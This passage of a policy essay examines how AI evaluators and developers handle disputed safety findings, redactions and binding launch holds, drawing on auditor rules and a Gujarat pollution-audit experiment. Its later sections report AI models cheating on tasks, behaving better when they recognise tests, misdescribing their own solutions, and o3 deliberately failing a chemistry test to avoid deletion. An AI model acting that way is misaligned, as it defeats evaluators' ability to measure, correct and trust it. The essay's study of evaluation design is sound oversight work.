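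The two figures are surprisingly close, but this only weakly supports METR's conclusion. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and Cotra's estimate is so uncertain that it would have matched a wide range of answers. The index is better evidence, but on its own it is compatible with an acceleration of only 1.1. A reader who is confident that the figure is close to two is mostly trusting METR's judgement of evidence that Anthropic withheld.

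### How to publish a disagreement

A published rebuttal is a developer's response to a finding it disputes, released alongside the finding. It lets a careful developer defend itself against a false alarm, but a careless developer can also write a rebuttal.

In the example at the start, a published finding caused a developer a loss of 30, and the careless developer refused testing because its expected loss was 13. If a well-written rebuttal halves the damage whether or not the finding is true, the careless developer's expected loss falls to 1 + (0.40 × 15) = 7, and it agrees to be tested. If a rebuttal works only against false findings, its expected loss stays at 13, while the careful developer's falls from 2.5 towards 1. A good design therefore makes false findings much easier to rebut than true ones.

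#### Joint publication

The developer and the evaluator could publish their accounts on the same day, so that the developer's version does not dominate the news before anyone has read the evaluator's. But separate accounts can easily fail to address the same points, as OpenAI's and METR's accounts of the cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol did.

A joint statement can prevent this. In civil cases in England and Wales, a court can tell opposing experts to discuss the issues and write one, setting out where they agree, where they disagree and why. METR and Anthropic could have done the same for the August risk report. They might have agreed that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97 and disagreed over whether "less than two" was a fair description. Readers would then have known that the argument was about wording and could have judged it without technical knowledge.

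A developer whose agreement is needed could stall or bargain for softer language. The testing contract could set a deadline, after which the evaluator publishes its own account and notes that the developer did not complete its part.

#### Comments printed in the evaluator's report

The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, normally sends a draft report to the agency concerned and usually gives it up to 30 days to comment. The office then prints the agency's comments with the final report and explains where it disagrees with them. The agency gets a fair hearing, but it does not control the text and cannot prevent publication by refusing to reply.

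Publishing a developer's comments would also show readers what the developer asked an evaluator to change. Jurkovic and colleagues made minor changes to their October review after hearing from Anthropic, and said these had not affected their conclusions. If they had printed Anthropic's comments, readers could have checked that claim.

A developer's printed comments can be as empty as any other reply, but if the developer avoids a question, the evaluator can point that out directly below. For routine assessments, this is probably better than a joint statement because it needs less cooperation from the developer.

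#### A duty to disclose disagreements

Both designs depend on the evaluator still being there to publish. A developer could end the relationship before a disagreement becomes public, as companies once could with their financial auditors.

US securities rules require a listed company to tell the Securities and Exchange Commission within four business days if it dismisses its auditor or its auditor resigns. Under Item 304 of the Commission's Regulation S-K, the company must also disclose certain disagreements with that auditor from its last two financial years and the period since. The rule covers disagreements about accounting, disclosure or the scope of the audit that were serious enough that the auditor would have mentioned them in its report if they had not been settled. The company must disclose these disagreements even if they were settled.

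The company must then show its account to the former auditor and ask for a letter stating whether the auditor agrees with it. The letter becomes public too. If the company consulted the new auditor about the disputed issue before hiring it, the company must also disclose that, which discourages it from looking for an auditor with a more agreeable opinion.

An agreement on AI testing could copy most of this. A developer could still end an evaluator's access, decline to renew it or leave the evaluator out of the tests of a new model, but it would have to publish any serious disagreements with the evaluator from the previous two years. The evaluator could then confirm or correct the developer's account.

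Including disagreements about scope would be particularly useful. Midway through METR's assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR had not reached a conclusion on this, so Anthropic had no finding to rebut or redact. METR told readers about the change, but no known term of their agreement required Anthropic to explain it.

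The rule for auditors depends on legal penalties for false filings, which a voluntary agreement between a developer and an evaluator would lack. Few companies that change auditors report a disagreement. Serious disagreements may be rare, but auditors may also give way, or the two sides may avoid calling their dispute a disagreement. The rule also requires no report from a company that keeps its auditor, however much the two argue.

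### What readers learn from two opposed statements

Suppose an evaluator reports that a developer's monitoring is inadequate, the developer replies that the evaluator has misunderstood it, and the evidence is secret. How much readers should trust the evaluator's finding depends on how often developers dispute true findings.

Readers can learn more when a developer does not dispute a finding than when it does. Suppose 80% of published adverse findings are right, and developers dispute 90% of the wrong ones but also 60% of the right ones, because they lose little by doing so. A rebuttal should then lower a reader's estimate of the probability that a finding is right only from 80% to 73%, while the lack of one should raise it to 94%.

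Now suppose an independent expert checks each rebuttal against the evidence, and developers dispute only 10% of correct findings because they fear being exposed. Readers who see a rebuttal should then lower their estimate of the probability that the finding is correct to 31%. The same rebuttal is much more convincing than it would be without the check.

Barring developers from using evidence that they keep hidden could make rebuttals more reliable. To argue that a secret monitoring record refuted the finding, a developer would have to publish the relevant part. American courts similarly do not generally let a party rely on its lawyer's advice while keeping that advice from the other side. The rule would be hard on a careful developer whose best evidence really was too dangerous to publish, so it might need to let that developer show the evidence to an independent expert instead.

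#### When the developer agrees

Anthropic mostly did not dispute METR's assessment. McCandlish said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, wrote in a letter of 4 December to a British parliamentary committee that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions.

A developer is usually more convincing when it accepts a finding than when it disputes one, because a developer that only wanted to look safe would rather deny the problem. But this finding might also have pleased investors, so Anthropic may have had less reason to deny it.

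General agreement can also hide a specific disagreement. White did not mention METR's criticism that the August report had understated the acceleration. Readers of the letter cannot tell whether Anthropic accepts this criticism, still defends its wording or would rather not discuss it. If Anthropic had a duty to disclose disagreements, it would have had to take a position on the criticism.

### Describing what is missing

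METR's right to describe redactions solves part of the problem. Without it, readers might have thought that the index was METR's main evidence, found the range of 1.1 to 2.9 unconvincing and dismissed the conclusion. Because METR described what was redacted, they know that it had stronger reasons and roughly what kind of evidence those reasons depended on. Mowshowitz inferred this, and read the public argument as only the part of METR's case that it was allowed to make. He would have liked fewer redactions but thought them acceptable if they were necessary to get the report at all.

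The descriptions also help other people ask for the missing evidence, but they do not let readers check whether METR interpreted it correctly. METR said that the public had to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal, and that some redactions were hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticize redactions could affect its future access to companies. A standard form would leave less of this criticism to the evaluator's discretion. For each important redaction, the form could require the evaluator to state whether the removed evidence strengthened or weakened its conclusion and whether it accepted the developer's reason for the redaction. Readers would get more information, and a developer could not easily blame an evaluator for answering questions that every evaluator must answer.

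Evaluators can also compare a developer's public report with the private version, as METR did for Anthropic's August 2026 report and 2025 sabotage risk report. This is a good way to catch redactions that mislead readers. Readers learned from METR's comparison that "not yet by a factor of 2" meant a factor close to two, although neither METR nor Anthropic published the private report in full.

### An unredacted copy for a third body

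A third body could read the complete report and tell the public whether the evidence supports the conclusions and whether each redaction was justified. The public would then no longer have to rely on METR alone, and the redacted material would still be kept from Anthropic's competitors.

On 27 November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked Anthropic for METR's full report or an explanation of each redaction, according to *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026). White refused on 4 December, saying the information was highly commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers' work. She accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard to verify, and called this a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

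Byrne (2026) wrote back the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He accepted that there was a case for withholding the material from the public, but not from a committee that could keep it private. He also thought Anthropic's explanation reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

Anthropic's stated reason, protecting secrets from competitors, justifies keeping the evidence out of a public report much better than it justifies refusing to share a confidential copy. Competitors would benefit from a confidential copy only if somebody leaked it. Leaks are a real risk with a parliamentary committee, whose members are politicians, not security specialists, but Anthropic could reduce that risk by letting a few people read the report in a secure room. If it also refuses this, outsiders will have more reason to doubt that protecting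 secrets was its only motive.

Mowshowitz suggested that the US Congress should see the full report and supported calls for Congress to subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena would not require the company's consent, but a committee has little practical power to punish a company that refuses to hand over evidence. The committee would also need experts to interpret the evidence.

A third body adds more when it works independently of the evaluator. Suppose readers start out thinking that a conclusion is equally likely to be right or wrong, and that the evaluator judges such questions correctly 80% of the time. If the evaluator supports the conclusion, readers should be 80% confident in it. If a third body with the same accuracy independently agrees, their confidence should rise to 94%. It should rise by less if both bodies worked from the same data, because any gap in the data could mislead them both.

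The complete METR report can include only what METR managed to examine. Anthropic could decline METR's requests, and it cancelled the check of how it divided its computing power. A parliamentary committee that read the report without redactions would still not learn how much of that computing power went to safety. To find out, it would need the right to ask Anthropic for new evidence.

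## How binding consequences change the tests and the testers

Evaluators may report different findings if their findings can delay a launch. A developer that faces a costly delay has a reason to prevent adverse findings, and an evaluator that can cause the delay has its effects to consider as well as the evidence. The main argument against response commitments is that outsiders may learn more from candid, non-binding findings than from binding findings they cannot trust.

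### How people bend a test that matters

In the worked example, a careless developer that is free to ignore findings has little reason to look for a lenient evaluator. Once each adverse finding causes a delay costing 50, the developer saves an average of 15 per launch by using an evaluator that finds problems in 10% of the developer's models instead of 40%. It can save the same amount by narrowing the evaluator's scope or access.

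Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, pointed out that the White House Accord calls for independent assessments without defining who may carry them out or what independence requires. Two developers could therefore keep the same pledge with assessments of very different rigour. Desai runs an audit firm that sells AI assessments and would gain from stricter rules, but the accord does lack these definitions. Competition between evaluators could widen the differences in rigour. An auditor writing in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) warned that careless auditors can undercut those who do the work properly.

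Developers already choose their testers. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to UK AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026). That choice may have had nothing to do with avoiding bad results, but a developer required to delay a release because of test findings would have a stronger motive to bypass a tester.

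Evaluators may also soften their findings. An evaluator that relies on developers for models, money or future invitations risks more by stopping a launch than by writing a critical paragraph. It can soften a borderline result without lying by calling it "inconclusive" and recommending further research. In September 2026, more than 100 researchers and heads of organizations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which addresses this pressure by asking developers not to make any payment depend on the findings, to protect evaluators from retaliatory lawsuits, and to accept funding arrangements that would continue after unflattering results. None of the letter's five conditions requires a developer to act on a finding, but all of them would matter more if developers had to.

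The power to delay a launch can also corrupt an evaluator in the opposite direction. If a hold costs the developer 50, the evaluator can ask for a longer contract or wider access in return for clearing the model quickly. An evaluator who believes that AI development should slow down can keep asking for one more test. Even a scrupulous evaluator may hold back too many models, since the public would blame it for a disaster but not for a developer's lost sales.

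Finally, the two sides may argue about the wording of the trigger instead of the danger. METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success and about 11 hours if it didn't. If an agreement had required holding back any model with a time horizon above 24 hours, the launch would have depended on how the agreement treated cheating. A developer could also train a model to score just below the trigger on the agreed test without making it any safer outside that test.

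### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on these incentives comes from pollution audits of factories. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year randomised experiment in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, the state had required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited in three seasons, measured pollutants in the waste water and chimney smoke, and reported to the plant and the state regulator.

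The regulator could respond to a bad report by fining a plant, closing it or cutting off its water and electricity. It had disconnected about one in ten of the plants in the year before the experiment. It could also strike off auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one cost about 40,000 at a typical textile plant. Many auditors probably did not take all the measurements. The regulator considered the reports too inaccurate to use and barely reviewed them.

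The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers left about half under the old system and changed four things for the rest.

| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, about 24,000 rupees on average | A central pool, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees |
| Who checked the readings | Almost nobody | Engineering colleges, which repeated a random 20% without warning |
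| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, pay ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees according to how well readings matched the repeats |

Towards the end, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old system, and the auditors of those plants did not know this might happen. These back-checks exposed widespread false reporting. For particles in chimney smoke, the auditors had reported 7% of readings as above the legal limit, but the back-checks found 59% above it. The auditors had reported 73% in a narrow band just below the limit, where the back-checks found 19%. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit.

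Under the reformed system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report compliance falsely. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully at the reformed plants, so the improvement did not come simply from hiring more honest firms. Some false reporting continued at the reformed plants, where auditors reported 39% of particle readings as just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

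About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed plants than at the others. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed.

Duflo and colleagues traced this pattern to the regulator's penalties, since the plants that reduced their pollution were those with the most to lose from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

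The Gujarat case therefore supports the critics' diagnosis, since auditors wrote false reports when the companies that chose and paid them could be penalized. The remedy changed who appointed, paid and checked the auditors but left the penalties in place. Removing the penalties might have made false reports less likely, but the plants would then have had less reason to clean up.

The experiment had no group without penalties, so it could not measure this trade-off directly. It also could not separate the effects of the four changes, although reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that the pay helped. The experiment lasted only two years, and auditors might eventually have learned to collude with the people checking them.

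### Independent appointment and funding for AI evaluators

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes similar changes for AI. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditing firms, fund their work through an opt-in industry fee and assign them to audits, so developers would no longer choose their own auditors. According to the proposal, AI safety currently depends entirely on tests by developers or vendors they select. This slightly overstates the problem, because government institutes also test models, although developers decide whether to give them access.

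One weakness is that developers would pay the fee only if they chose to join. Gujarat's audits were compulsory, yet about 30% of plants in the experiment failed to file one each year, and the researchers saw signs that these included especially dirty plants. A careless AI developer could avoid a voluntary scheme even more easily. The clearinghouse would also need protection from political pressure. According to the proposal, recent Supreme Court decisions have exposed federal agencies to more partisan influence. A government that could steer the assignments could favour or punish particular developers.

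Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests an alternative: a pooled fund run by an independent body. Assessors would need a record of adversarial testing and strong internal security to qualify. The fund would weaken the link between a favourable report and an assessor's next payment. It would not by itself stop a developer from choosing the friendliest qualified assessor, so how assessors are assigned matters as much as the funding.

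Random assignment would be harder for AI than for factories. In the experiment's first year, Gujarat had 42 audit firms doing fairly standard work. Few organizations can test a frontier model for deception, and a new team may need weeks to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggested longer assignments when auditors must put a lot of work into understanding a client. Developers also have sound security reasons to screen evaluators' staff, but an appointing body could require them to justify each rejection, to keep them from using screening to choose their evaluators.

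One advantage of a small market is that a well-known evaluator has a reputation to protect. METR would lose much of its value to everyone, including developers, if the public caught it hiding a dangerous result. Duflo and colleagues accepted that concentrated markets can encourage better audits, but thought recent American financial history showed that reputation was not enough without oversight.

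Back-checks would provide some of that oversight. A second team could repeat a random fifth of an evaluator's tests on the same saved version of the model, without telling the first team which ones. This would expose invented or careless results. But a second AI team can often only repeat an imperfect test, whereas the engineering colleges in Gujarat could measure the pollution itself. If the model behaves unusually well whenever it is tested, both teams may be wrong in the same way.

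### How many holds would be false alarms

Independent evaluators still make honest mistakes, and a fixed trigger can turn a small mistake into a long delay. Suppose a model must wait if it completes a type of cyberattack in more than 5% of attempts, and evaluators make 100 attempts. By chance, a model with a true success rate of 4% will exceed the trigger 21% of the time, and one with a true rate of 7% will stay at or below it 29% of the time. With 1,000 attempts, these error rates fall to about 5% and less than 1%. More attempts reduce chance errors, but they do not correct a test that measures the wrong thing.

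The share of holds that are mistaken also depends on how common dangerous models are. Suppose developers plan to launch 1,000 models, of which 100 have a fault serious enough to justify a delay. The test detects 80% of the faulty models and wrongly flags 15% of the sound ones, so it stops 80 faulty models and 135 sound ones. Of these 215 holds, 63% are false alarms, even though the test classifies most faulty models and most sound ones correctly.

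The table shows how the result changes under other invented assumptions.

| Assumption | Faulty models held | Sound models held | Share of holds that are false alarms | Faulty models released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of 1,000 models are faulty | 80 | 135 | 63% | 20 |
| 300 of 1,000 models are faulty | 240 | 105 | 30% | 60 |
| 100 are faulty, and a second independent test must confirm each finding | 64 | 20 | 24% | 36 |
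| 100 are faulty, but half of those the test would catch recognize it and behave well | 40 | 135 | 77% | 60 |

Holds can be a good policy even when a high share of them are false alarms. In the first row, 37% of holds stop a faulty model. If a hold costs 50, it is worth imposing when releasing a faulty model would cause more than about 134 in harm, including harm to the public.

At a false-alarm rate of 15%, however, the careful developer would only just sign, because its expected loss from access with a hold is 8.5 and its reputation is worth 10. Repeated false alarms would also give developers a good argument for ignoring the next finding, even if it was correct.

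### What tests in 2026 can support

The last row of the table may be the most realistic. O'Brien reports in *Evaluation Awareness* that in UK AISI's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. It disclosed this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. Evaluators who looked only for explicit remarks would have missed most of the model's awareness.

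In Apollo Research's tests, the same model remarked much more often that it was being tested. Apollo received one early version on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January, and found no egregious misalignment. But it did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, according to a system card passage quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*. As with GPT-6 Astra, a hold tied to a list of dangerous behaviours would not have delayed the launch.

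A model can behave very differently when it knows it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of runs. It cheated in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence made little difference to Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The experiment took only a couple of days, and peralice called the results very tentative.

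In other runs, peralice's automated grader flagged Fable for cheating. The flags at first looked like mistakes because Fable's account of its work seemed honest, but closer inspection showed that Fable had misdescribed its solutions. If such a flag had delayed a launch, the developer could have argued persuasively, but wrongly, that it was a false alarm.

Anthropic tries to measure the problem. In 43% of the transcripts in its own audit, Claude Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and let this influence a substantive choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objected that the company said little about how the model's behaviour changed. Readers cannot correct the test results for the effect without knowing its direction and size.

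The effect of test awareness can vary between models and tasks. In the robot-control tests of *SayDo* (2026), DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of episodes where its reasoning showed suspicion of a test and 39% where it did not, but awareness did not seem to influence outcomes systematically. In one episode, a model guessed that refusing might be the correct answer, then decided that the test probably called for pouring a liquid, and poured it. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model may also cause false alarms by behaving badly because it realizes that its actions in a simulation have no real consequences.

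Some results are much stronger evidence than others. If a jailbreak works, the developer can reproduce it within minutes. If a model completes a difficult cyberattack without cheating, it must be able to carry one out. A failure is weaker evidence because the model may have failed on purpose. O'Brien describes a chemistry test in which OpenAI's o3 read a hidden note warning that models with high scores would be deleted. The model worked out all the correct answers, then deliberately gave enough wrong ones to fail.

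Evidence about a model's intentions is usually the weakest. In an article on its alignment research, Anthropic explained that how much an alarming transcript matters depends on whether a similar situation could arise in real use and whether the model would behave the same way there. Evaluators often cannot answer either question before launch.

### Matching the consequence to the evidence

A developer can respond to weak findings without delaying a launch for each one. It could promise to answer every credible finding in writing, and to delay a launch only when the evidence is strong. Strong evidence might mean a jailbreak that the developer can reproduce or a dangerous ability that two evaluators have independently confirmed.

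Suppose, with the earlier figures, that a written answer costs 1 and a hold begins only if a second independent test confirms the finding. The careful developer must answer false alarms 15% of the time but faces a hold only 2.25% of the time, so its expected cost falls from 8.5 to about 2.3. If 40% of the careless developer's launches produce a true adverse finding and the second test confirms 80% of them, its expected cost is 17.4. The careless developer still refuses to sign, so the lighter rule still separates the two developers but causes far fewer mistaken delays.

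However, more faulty models get through, 36 instead of 20 among the 1,000 launches in the table. The benefit also shrinks if both tests give wrong results for the same models, as might happen when a model recognizes both tests.

Developers could apply the same principle to their own claims. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) sets out a framework for restricting safety claims when there is evidence that a model behaves differently in tests and in real use. A developer using it would have to treat a clean result as weak evidence of safety if the model had recognized the test. Anthropic took a small step of this kind in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, when it raised its assessment of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents during cybersecurity evaluations, but still released the models.

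Matching consequences to the strength of the evidence is awkward for deception and loss of control, because tests of a model's intentions rarely produce strong evidence. The agreement might stop a launch over a jailbreak but require only a letter about a model that could be deceiving its developer, and it would be least likely to delay the models that deceive best.

An agreement could partly address this by giving evaluators more time when their results are inconclusive. Apollo, for example, could have had two more weeks to run the experiments it thought Opus 4.6 needed. The extension would end on a fixed date unless the experiments produced strong evidence, so an evaluator could not prolong it indefinitely. However, the developer in the worked example would lose 10 from a two-week delay, so a careful developer would accept the rule only if inconclusive results were fairly rare or if it could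 do something to prevent them.

A careful developer could try to reduce false alarms by giving evaluators better access. Charnock and colleagues expect more time and deeper access to reduce both missed dangers and overstated ones. If better access cut the false alarm rate from 15% to 5% under a rule that imposed a hold after every finding, the careful developer would save an average of 5 per launch. The careless developer would lose, because evaluators would catch more of its real faults. Binding consequences can therefore give careful developers a reason to ask for more testing, even though they give careless ones a reason to restrict it.
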